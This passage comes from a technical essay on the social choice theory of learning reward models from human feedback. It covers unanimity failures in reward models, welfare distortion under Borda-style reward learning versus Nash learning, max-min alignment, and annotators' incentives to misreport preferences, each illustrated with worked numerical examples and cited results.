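2. Assign every point in that space to the nearest response in the dataset. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space that response $y$ receives.
3. Multiply the loss on each pair $y, z$ by $w(y)\,w(z)$, and multiply the penalty on each score by that response's weight.

The four versions of red now share the region that one version had before, so green keeps almost all its weight. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that preference rates change gradually across the space of responses. They also ran a test in which language models wrote answers to a single prompt and judged them. Adding approximate clones changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. Because the test used one prompt and simulated annotators, it illustrates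 the theorem but doesn't measure how much the problem affects real datasets.

Halpern and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee depends on how developers measure distance. In the weighted fit, $g$ becomes green's share of the space rather than of the sample. If the representation gives green 30% of the space, red ranks first, and if it gives green 15%, blue ranks first. The weighting protects the ranking from accidental duplication, but whoever chooses the representation then decides whether red or blue comes first.

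### Scores that share parameters

The discussion so far has assumed that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so adjusting one score changes others too. Sharing parameters lets the model score responses that nobody has judged, but guarantees that hold for independent scores may no longer hold.

The most basic of these guarantees is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. A fit with independent scores always satisfies it. If everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, then anyone who prefers $z$ to some third response must also prefer $y$ to that response. So $y$ is preferred to each other response at least as often as $z$ is, and everyone prefers it to $z$ itself, so $y$ has the higher Borda score.

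*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that this guarantee can fail for linear rewards. In a linear reward model, each response has fixed numerical features and its score is a weighted sum of them. This resembles a reward model that keeps a language model's internal features fixed and trains only the final layer. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how the counterexample works. It starts with three responses with two features each: A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0).

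Suppose two thirds of the population value the sum of the features, so they rank A, B, C. The remaining third want the first feature to be as low as possible, so they rank C, B, A and disagree with the majority about every pair. The best linear fit is about 0.47 times the first feature, with zero weight on the second.

Now suppose each response also has a near-copy, with the copy of C at (−0.01, 0.02). The larger group prefers this copy to C because its features add up to 0.01 instead of 0. The smaller group also prefers it, because its first feature is lower. But its fitted score is about 0.005 lower than C's. The new comparisons barely change the fit because they almost repeat the old ones, and the larger group prefers the copy for its second feature, which doesn't affect the fitted score.

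Hollender and Kraiczy compare the size of the parameters to a limited budget. When people disagree, the fit penalizes large gaps between scores in either direction, so the parameters can't grow freely. Comparisons have the most influence on how the fit uses this budget when the responses have very different features or when many comparisons share the same direction. A unanimous preference between two similar responses has very little influence.

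More flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

These are worst-case results. The researchers fix the type of reward model first and then construct responses to make it fail, using more responses for more flexible models. The two responses in the reversed pair are also nearly identical. In the example above, a gap of 0.005 would change the odds between them by only about 5% at a KL coefficient of 0.1. The proofs don't show how often reversals happen in real data or how large they are.

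Full agreement is also rare among many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because one response can easily be better than another on all of them. Violating unanimity would then mean giving a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

Changing the data can restore the guarantee for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally, the two responses are always the same distance apart, and at least two voters differ. Covering all directions is not enough if the distances vary. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling the feature differences, but they may have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones to cover every direction.

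Even with such ideal data, the fit can still contradict the majority when some ranking agrees with every majority. Hollender and Kraiczy are not sure that the fit should always follow the majority. If two groups want opposite things, a rule that always follows the majority would switch completely from one group's ranking to the other's as one of them grows from 49% to 51%.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the fitting procedure instead of the data. Its algorithm learns linear scores that contradict unanimous and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit does, but it does not eliminate these failures.

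### What richer features can and cannot fix

Features also limit which responses a reward model can tell apart. Suppose its features distinguish green from red and blue but have the same values for red and blue. The model must then give red and blue the same score. Richer features would let it score the two differently, but it would then have to fit a conflict that no set of scores can fully represent.

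Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, put this in mathematical form. They measure a reward model's excess loss, which is how much its average loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every preference rate. Write $\bar p$ for the true preference rate on a pair, and $\tilde p$ for the average rate over all the pairs that look the same to the reward model. The excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

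$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here the KL divergence compares two preference rates instead of two policies. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises when the remaining preference rates don't fit any single set of scores. In the five-person example, averaging over the three pairs of different colours gives:

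| What the features distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.244 | 0 | 0.244 |
| Green from the other two | 0.116 | 0 | 0.116 |
| All three colours | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

In the middle row, red and blue both score about 1.39 points above green, so the model predicts that 80% of people prefer each of them to green, which is the correct average. Once the features separate red from blue, all the remaining error is agreement cost. The model also now ranks red above blue, although most people prefer blue. This error can arise without a majority cycle, as it does here, where blue is a Condorcet winner. It arises whenever the score gaps implied by the preference rates don't add up.

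Dong and colleagues prove that making the features finer never increases the embedding loss and never decreases a lower bound on the agreement cost. They measured both the loss and the cost on synthetic preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot conversations. Embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they added features, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

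That conclusion does not follow from the split alone. A reward model with finer features can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit, its lowest possible total loss can't be higher. In the table above it is slightly lower. If the total rises in an experiment, something else must contribute, such as incomplete optimisation or the difficulty of fitting many scores to limited data. These problems are good practical reasons to avoid needlessly detailed features, but they are different from a conflict between people.

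The split still helps decide what to improve. Better features can remove embedding loss. Once they distinguish all the responses that people distinguish, any excess loss that remains under a perfect fit comes from forcing the preferences into a single set of scores. Reducing that loss requires a different kind of model, such as a collection of reward models that together match the observed rates.

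## What users lose when only choices are recorded

Even a collection of reward models that matched every preference rate would leave out how much people care. Suppose 21% of users prefer response A to response B, and A is worth 3 units more to them. The other 79% prefer B, but only by 0.5 units. Suppose also that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with that person's own utilities in place of the scores. (A utility is a number for how much a response is worth to someone.) People in the first group then pick A 95% of the time and people in the second pick it 38% of the time, so the preference rate for A is

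$$0.21\,\sigma(3) + 0.79\,\sigma(-0.5) = 0.498.$$

A reward model fitted to this rate scores B higher than A by less than 0.01 points, even though A's average utility is higher by $0.21 \times 3 - 0.79 \times 0.5 = 0.235$.

The labels understate the first group's preference because the logistic function flattens as preferences get stronger. Strengthening a preference from 0 to 0.5 units raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 62%, but strengthening it from 3 to 3.5 units raises that chance only from 95% to 97%. If people always chose the response they liked better, the labels would not reflect preference strength, and A would lose by 21 to 79.

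A 50–50 split between responses A and B can come from a population where everyone is indifferent, or from one where half prefer A by 3 units of utility and half prefer B by 3 units. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises whenever the probability of choosing a response isn't a linear function of the difference in utility. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the ambiguity if each label comes from a different, anonymous person.

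The example relies on the debatable assumptions that we can compare one person's units with another's and that people who choose consistently care more. The second is debatable because a careless annotator with strong views would look the same as a careful one with weak views.

### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much welfare users can lose because of this missing information. They define social welfare as a policy's average utility across users. A method's distortion is the best achievable social welfare divided by the welfare the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users in that population get half the welfare they could have had.

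In their model every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The parameter $\eta$ measures how sharply choices follow utility. (The paper writes it as β, but η avoids confusion with the KL coefficient.) At $\eta = 0$ people choose at random, and as $\eta$ grows they choose the response with the higher utility more and more reliably. The bounds depend on the quantity

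$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ once $\eta$ is large.

With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\eta)$, even with unlimited users. Standard reward learning without a KL penalty always picks the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$ and, when $\eta$ is large, at least about $\eta$. The distortion therefore grows between linearly and quadratically in $\eta$.

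| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The limit on all methods comes from a population that splits 50–50 on every pair of responses. Suppose that $\eta = 4.6$ and that 2.3% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The remaining 97.7% get nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. The first group chooses the special response almost every time, and the second chooses against it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so the comparisons can't be used to identify the special response. Its average utility is about 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for the others, a ratio of 2.34.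 With many responses to choose from, any method is unlikely to find it.

The loss in this example is large as a ratio but small in absolute terms, about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If every response were worth 0.5 more to everyone, people would make the same choices, but the ratio would fall from 2.34 to 1.03. High distortion means that a method can miss most of the available welfare when little is available, but users don't necessarily lose a lot.

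The bounds also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could be less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

### A game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on preference rates instead of scores, attains the lower limit $D(\eta)$. It treats training as a game. Consider three responses and a population in which 25% rank them A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and the other 35% rank them C, A, B. Majorities then go in a circle:

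| Pair | Preference rate | Margin (wins minus losses) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.2 |
| B over C | 65% | 0.3 |
| C over A | 75% | 0.5 |

C has the highest Borda score, so a standard reward model ranks it first. In the game, two players each choose a policy for the same prompt. Each policy writes a response, and a random member of the population picks the one they prefer. The game then proceeds as follows:

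1. If the first player always writes C, the second can always write B and win 65% of the time.
2. The first player can answer that by always writing A, which beats B 60% of the time.
3. The second player can return to C, which beats A 75% of the time, and the chase starts again.
4. It ends only when both players mix the responses so that neither can gain by changing.

No rival can beat a mixture of 30% A, 50% B and 20% C on average, so this mixture is the maximal lottery for this population. Against a rival that always writes A, its expected loss from writing B ($0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$) equals its expected gain from writing C ($0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$). The expected gain and loss are both 0.06 against a rival that always writes B, and both 0.15 against one that always writes C.

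Language models can write far too many responses for anyone to tabulate the margins. Developers instead train a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They then train the policy by self-play against earlier versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues describe a form of this game that has a KL penalty for each player and exactly one equilibrium.

The proof that Nash learning attains $D(\eta)$ is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $1/4$. A straight line joining its points at 0 and $\eta$ has the smaller slope $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12)/\eta$. Gölz and colleagues use these slopes to bound every preference rate in terms of the average utilities $U(x)$ and $U(y)$:

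$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\Big(\tfrac14\,U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\Big).$$

Now draw $x$ from the Nash policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest welfare. The Nash policy doesn't lose on average to any rival, so the left side averages at least zero. A quarter of the Nash policy's welfare must then be at least $\ell$ times the best possible welfare. The best possible welfare is therefore at most $1/(4\ell) = D(\eta)$ times the Nash policy's. The proof for standard reward learning uses this kind of bound twice, so its result is squared.

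Nash learning does not recover the missing information about preference strength. In the opening example, B wins 50.2% of comparisons, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy always produces B, even though A has the higher average utility. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), the researchers who introduced Nash learning argued that it can produce more varied responses than reward-based methods. It can do so when majority preferences form a cycle, but if nothing else restrains the policy, a response that narrowly beats every rival gets all the probability.

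Halpern and colleagues note that adding very close paraphrases of a response can affect a maximal lottery, although adding exact copies doesn't.

### What changes with a KL penalty

Developers usually keep the policy near its starting model, so Gölz and colleagues also compare each method with the best policy that is no further from that model. Nash learning keeps the guarantee of $D(\eta)$ for every starting model and every limit on the KL divergence. The proof still works because the Nash policy does not lose to any permitted policy, including the best one.

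For standard reward learning the worst case becomes much worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$, as a version of their construction with $\eta = 4.6$ illustrates. Suppose users could receive a detailed answer, a plain answer or a niche answer:

| | Detailed | Plain | Niche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 96% of users | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Utility for 4% of users | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

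Suppose the comparison data contain 200 detailed answers for every plain or niche one, so that nearly every plain or niche answer is compared with a detailed one. Niche answers win 4.9% of these comparisons and plain answers 4.6%, so the reward model scores the niche answer higher than the plain one. This matters only if the policy can't write the detailed answer, which scores highest of all. Suppose it can't, because the starting model almost never writes that answer and the KL limit keeps the policy too close to the starting model. The trained policy then gives the niche answer, which leaves users with about a fifth of the welfare they would get from the plain one. At $\eta = 10$, with a much smaller minority and an even more lopsided sample, the same construction can make the plain answer more than 600 times better than the niche one.

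The construction requires comparison data very different from what the starting model writes. A developer who uses a public reward model creates this kind of mismatch, though probably a much milder one. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how large the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. They also show that if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, the distortion of standard reward learning has no upper limit at any positive $\eta$.

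Later work may qualify the exponential result. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, co-authored by Haghtalab, with a title that describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### Protecting the worst-off group

Maximising average utility can leave a small group badly off. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to prevent this by maximising the welfare of whichever group fares worst. As Gölz and colleagues describe this kind of method, developers sort annotators into groups with similar preferences and fit a separate reward model to each group. They then train one policy to make the lowest group's average reward as high as possible:

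$$\max_\pi \; \min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(y)\big].$$

In the earlier example, 21% of users prefer A by 3 units and 79% prefer B by 0.5. If each group gets 0 from the response it likes less, the max-min policy produces A one time in seven, which gives both groups an average of 0.43. Always producing A would give the population an average of 0.63 but leave the larger group with nothing. Making the groups equal therefore loses about a third of the achievable welfare. The max-min policy also does not depend on the groups' sizes, so it would be the same if the first group were 1% of users.

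The groups are hard to identify. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) classifies MaxMin-RLHF as a method that optimises over hidden user types. Gölz and colleagues see no hope of sorting users into types if each user supplies one anonymous comparison. MaxMin-RLHF also gives groups a reason to misreport their preferences.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. The paper requires any method of combining utilities to rank responses the same way under every set of utilities that fits people's choices. It proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' utilities (possibly plus a constant) meets this requirement. Taking the minimum therefore fails, as does Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together.

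We can see why by adding a constant to everything one group receives, which has no effect on its choices:

| Change to the utilities | Worst-off group's utility from A | Worst-off group's utility from B | Better response by max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Add 1 for the group that prefers B | 1 | 0 | A |
| Add 1 for the group that prefers A | 0 | 0.5 | B |

In all three cases, A's average utility is 0.235 higher than B's. A developer could make max-min well defined by adopting a convention, such as assigning 0 to everyone's least favourite response. The convention would determine who counts as worst off, and no comparison could show whether it was right.

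Shirali and colleagues favour the plain average because any other weighted sum counts some people more than others, though they add that a policymaker might have good reason to give disadvantaged people more weight. The average has a well-defined answer, unlike max-min, but they also prove that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous choices, which are the usual data.

### Asking annotators for more

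A second answer from the same person can reveal what a single answer hides. Suppose developers ask everyone about the same pair twice, and chance affects the two answers independently:

| Population | Chooses A on one question | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% |
| 21% prefer A by 3, 79% prefer B by 0.5 | 49.8% | 61% |
| Half prefer A by 3, half prefer B by 3 | 50% | 91% |

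People may remember their first answer, so it is better to ask them about different pairs. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences when utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. That distribution determines any measure of welfare, including egalitarian ones.

The second label helps only if developers record that the same person gave both. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower limit of $D(\eta)$ still applies to any method that rarely picks a response beaten by every rival, however many labels each user gives. Standard reward learning and maximal lotteries are both such methods, so collecting more labels per user doesn't get either below that limit.

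Shirali and colleagues show how to use paired labels in DPO. For a pair of responses, let $\Delta$ be a person's difference in utility and $\bar\Delta$ its average over the population. Standard training in effect treats the preference rate as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. Their correction adds a term for how much people differ:

$$P \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

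The correction uses a variance estimated from pairs of labels by the same person. In the opening example, the true share choosing A is 49.8%. The uncorrected formula predicts 56% and the corrected one 53%, which removes about half the error. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses over those with the highest average utility, and the correction reversed this. A stronger correction than the formula implies improved the results further.

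If developers can get a label from every type of user on each pair, they can recover the average preference exactly by training only on unanimous comparisons. Take two equally large groups, one preferring A by 3 and the other preferring B by 0.5. Their labels agree on A 36% of the time and on B 3% of the time. The ratio of these figures before rounding is $e^{2.5}$, where 2.5 is the sum of the groups' preferences for A (3 − 0.5). The other 61% of comparisons go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for any method that trains the policy directly on such labels and is sure to find the best policy. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores would avoid the waste but require more compute and storage.

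Other kinds of data can help too. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that asking annotators to pick the best of three responses reveals almost everything about the distribution of utilities, again under structural assumptions. They also cite work on response times. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference, but with language model responses, it may also mean that the text was short or that the annotator didn't read it. Developers could also ask people how strong their preference is, as Anthropic did in 2022.

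### Evidence beyond the worst case

The distortion bounds describe the worst possible population, and Gölz and colleagues ran no experiments. Shirali and colleagues tested some related claims on survey data from the Pew Research Center. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer, then checked how often the Borda ranking depended on which answers people were asked to compare. Changing those comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136.

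In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda ranking put the second-least-likely option first, although none of three political groups did. "Not at all likely" had the highest average estimated utility. These utilities came from a model of how the real respondents choose, so the survey can't confirm that the Borda winner would have left them worse off.

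Shirali and colleagues also trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 conversations, using labels from three simulated types of user who cared only about length. Models trained the standard way, on anonymous labels, agreed with the average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, while models trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. In this artificial case, the standard method was already close to the right ranking.

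In the most direct measurement of what users lose, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, treated 3,369 people's rescaled ratings of four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person, assuming everyone picks the coffee they rated higher, and used these comparisons to train policies for choosing a coffee. They then measured welfare using the ratings of people held out from training, both overall and for five overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home.

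Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in whichever group fared worst, which was worse than the 1.12 from choosing among the four coffees at random. It raised the population's average welfare but lowered welfare in several groups, which is possible because its guarantee covers only the average. A method that serves different coffees to different groups reduced the worst group's average distortion to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues prove that with enough data this method attains $D(\eta)$ in every group at once, and comes close to a distortion of 1 in groups whose members share a favourite, provided the KL limit allows the policy to choose it.

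When choices are perfectly consistent, $\eta$ and the worst-case bound are both infinite, yet the measured losses were modest. This may be partly because the experiment kept every policy, including those that set the benchmark, fairly close to random choice. The comparison also left out standard reward learning, so it doesn't show whether Nash learning's better worst-case guarantee makes real users better off.

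## How an annotator can gain by misreporting

The welfare results so far assume that people label honestly, but an annotator can sometimes get a better policy by lying. In the five-person colour example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana and Bob rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Honest answers give red 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. If Carla and Dario, who both rank blue first, claim to prefer green to red, blue comes first with 6 wins, ahead of red with 5 and green with 4.

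Carla and Dario succeeded by moving two of red's wins to green, a tactic that voting theorists call burying. Blue gained no wins. If Carla alone had misreported, red and blue would have tied at 6 wins each. In a policy trained with a KL coefficient of 0.1 from a model that produces each colour equally often, the two false answers raise blue's share of the output from under 5% to about 93%.

This lie arguably did no harm, because Blue is the Condorcet winner and Carla and Dario only restored the result that a majority vote would have given. The fact that someone can gain by lying does not by itself mean that anyone else loses.

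Burying can also leave everyone worse off. If Eve also buries red, Ana and Bob can no longer make red win, and their best reply is to claim that they too prefer green to red. Green then wins with 7, ahead of blue with 6 and red with 2, even though all five people really prefer red to green.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda's rule. Annotators can do the same, because the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores.

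### What strategyproof means

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state formally what it means that nobody can gain by misreporting. Write $D_i$ for annotator $i$'s honest labels, $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's labels, and $\pi(D_i, D_{-i})$ for the policy that the procedure produces from them. If $J_i(\pi)$ is annotator $i$'s utility from a policy, the procedure is strategyproof when

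$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\pi(D_i, D_{-i})\big)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\pi(D_i', D_{-i})\big)\big]$$

for every annotator $i$, every false report $D_i'$ and every possible $D_{-i}$. The expectation is there because labels are partly random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even an honest annotator sometimes picks the response they like less. In a weaker version, called ε-strategyproofness, no false report can gain anyone more than ε.

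A procedure fails this test if even one annotator in one possible population could gain by misreporting. A procedure that ignores every label and always produces the same response passes, so the test doesn't measure how good a policy is.

### Exaggerating a preference

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which the liar doesn't even need to reverse a preference. Each response has two features, and each annotator values a response at a weighted sum of them. The first annotator has weights (1, 0) and the second has weights (0, 1), so each cares about only one feature. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). The procedure adds up the annotators' estimated utilities and picks the response with the highest total. The first annotator can report honestly or pretend to have weights (1, −1), as if the second feature were actively unpleasant:

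| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's true utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator's true utility | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| First annotator's false report | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Honest reports lead to a, while the first annotator's false report leads to b. The change from a to b raises the first annotator's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0, so their total true utility falls from 1 to 0.75.

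The first annotator does prefer b, and the lie only triples the apparent strength of that preference, from a gap of 0.25 to 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator would choose b over a 68% of the time instead of 56%, so no single label would look suspicious.

The procedure in this example is Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method from 2024 that estimates each annotator's rewards separately and adds them up, with cautious estimates where the data are thin. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the welfare of whoever fares worst, isn't strategyproof either. Suppose the second annotator now has weights (1/2, 1/2), and so values a at 0.5 and b at 0.375. With honest reports the worst-off person gets 0.5 from a and 0.375 from b, so the method picks a. If the first annotator again reports (1, −1), they appear to get nothing from a, and the method picks b.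 (A policy that could mix the two responses would produce b four times in seven, and the first annotator would still gain.)

Under a max-min rule, an annotator can gain by appearing worse off than they are. Here, the switch to b raises total welfare from 1 to 1.125 but lowers the worst-off person's utility from 0.5 to 0.375. Whether the lie was harmful depends on whether the developer cares about total welfare or about the worst-off person.

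### How much damage one person can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can make Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. In a version of their construction with eleven annotators, ten value response a at 1 and response b at 0, while the eleventh values a at 0 and b at 0.01. In total, a is worth 10 and b is worth 0.01. But b also has a feature that nobody cares about, and the eleventh annotator pretends to care about it so much that b's reported value comes to just over 10. The method then picks b, which loses 99.9% of the achievable welfare. Reducing b's true value brings the loss as close to total as we like.

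The method caps the size of each annotator's weights. The lie works in this example because the ten honest annotators' preferences are weak enough that one person reporting weights at the cap can match all ten combined. If those ten also cared about *a* as strongly as the cap allows, the lie would fail.

The eleventh annotator can falsely report a very strong preference for b with ordinary labels, by picking b every time. An honest annotator who values a at 1 more than b picks a 73% of the time, and a method that infers each person's rewards from their choices treats perfect consistency as a sign of a very strong preference.

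One person has much less influence over an ordinary reward model, which pools everyone's labels. If all eleven annotators judge the pair equally often and the eleventh switches from near indifference to always choosing b, the preference rate for a falls from 71% to 66%, and a still wins easily. The "almost arbitrarily bad" result is about a method that adds up separately estimated rewards, and we shouldn't apply it to standard RLHF without further argument.

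Pooled training can still reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves this for a model in which utilities are linear in the features, the same kinds of questions come up in training and in use, and the trained policy chooses between two responses with the probabilities its scores imply. When labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, an annotator always gains by acting as if all their preferences were stronger than they are, whatever the others report. The gain keeps growing with the exaggeration, and in the limit the annotator picks their preferred response every time.

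Under the formal definition, an honest annotator chooses with the right amount of randomness, so this counts as misreporting. Most people wouldn't call it lying, because each answer matches the annotator's actual preference. The annotator gains only because everyone else sometimes answers against their own preference.

Pooled training in this model becomes strategyproof once every annotator answers without noise. Carla and Dario's labels also had no noise, but they gained by lying because the policy in their example used the scores differently. In this model, the policy picks between two colours drawn at random, and over many choices each colour appears in proportion to its wins. Carla and Dario's lie would leave blue's share at 6/15, cut red's from 7/15 to 5/15 and raise green's from 2/15 to 4/15. They like green least, so the lie would leave them worse off.

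Burying therefore helps the annotator only if training pushes the policy hard enough toward the highest score, as it does at a KL coefficient of 0.1. At a coefficient of 1, the same two false answers raise blue's share from 38% to 43%, but they also raise green's from 11% to 25%. This benefits only an annotator who finds red nearly as bad as green.

### Why no method can rule out lying cheaply

A theorem about elections, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, limits how far any procedure can remove these incentives and still serve people well. Suppose voters may rank the candidates in any order, a rule picks one winner, and at least three candidates could win. If the rule is strategyproof, it must be a dictatorship, in which the winner is always one particular voter's favourite.

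Kleine Buening and colleagues turn the theorem into a bound for RLHF as follows:

1. Take any election with $k$ voters. Set up a training problem with one prompt and one response for each candidate. Give each response a feature of its own, so that annotators can value the responses in any order.
2. Turn each voter into an annotator who values their first choice at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0, in the order of their ranking.
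3. Run a strategyproof RLHF method on this problem, and elect the candidate whose response it picks. Nobody can gain by lying in this election, because nobody can gain by lying to the RLHF method.
4. By the theorem, either the method always follows one annotator, or no more than two responses can ever win.
5. If it always follows one annotator, suppose that all the others rank that person's favourite last and agree on a different favourite, which the dictator ranks second. The dictator's choice is worth about 1 in total, while the alternative is worth about $k$.
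6. If no more than two responses can ever win, suppose that everyone agrees that two other responses are the best. Whatever the method picks is then worth almost nothing.

In the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ annotators achieves only about $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. More data can't help, because this limit holds even when the method learns every reported reward perfectly.

The bound also holds for rules that use chance. Gibbard later proved that any such rule, if strategyproof, must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed candidates. Imagine ten annotators who each love a different response and all value one compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, while each favourite is worth only about 1, but no dictator would pick the compromise because it is nobody's favourite. A two-candidate rule might include the compromise,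 so the proof of the bound uses a very large number of possible compromises. The mixture must then give at least one of them almost no chance, and the proof makes that one the compromise everybody likes.

Picking one annotator at random and producing that person's favourite response reaches the bound when no response is worth less than 0 to anyone. Each annotator has a $1/k$ chance of being picked, and then gets a response they like at least as much as the best compromise, so the expected total is at least $1/k$ of the best possible total. *Algorithmic Impact* shows that this guarantee disappears if a policy can also leave people worse off than choosing at random would. In its worst case, a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way. The annotator picked will usually come from the majority, and their favourite response will do the small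 group serious harm for little benefit.

### What the bound assumes

The proof covers every possible set of utilities even though it assumes linear rewards, because each response has its own feature. It also assumes that annotators could hold any ranking of the responses and that the method picks from at least three responses.

With only two responses, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the response you like less can only help it win. *Algorithmic Impact* extends this result to a policy that faces many separate choices between two responses. Voting on each choice is strategyproof if an extra vote for a response never lowers its chances. A chatbot's task doesn't naturally divide into such choices, because a prompt has countless possible replies. The theorem also doesn't cover median rules, which rely on other restrictions, or payment schemes, which change what annotators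 stand to gain.

The bound is also a worst case, in which people's preferences make compromise between dictators unusually hard. *Algorithmic Impact* estimated people's preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, with 2,387 annotators for the language model responses. In these datasets, following a random person lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare, and the loss was smaller where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly leaned the same way but differed in how strongly. These welfare results again rely on utilities inferred from people's choices.

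To gain by lying, annotators may also need information they don't have. Carla and Dario had to know that red was blue's main rival and that green was too weak to win. If the other three had liked green, the lie could have made green win. They also needed a red–green pair to judge, and developers normally decide who judges what. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, calls annotators strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule", but that is a lot to expect of someone paid to label text. In the pooled model above, however, exaggerating benefits an annotator whatever labels the others give, so it requires no knowledge of the others.

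*The Alignment Game* (2025) studies a training process in which two parties repeatedly select which of a model's outputs will shape its later versions. It proves that, in the long run, neither party can gain by misreporting, whatever the other reports. The proof covers only two parties and a particular selection process, so it doesn't remove the incentives to misreport when a reward model is fitted once to many people's labels.

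### Whether people really do this

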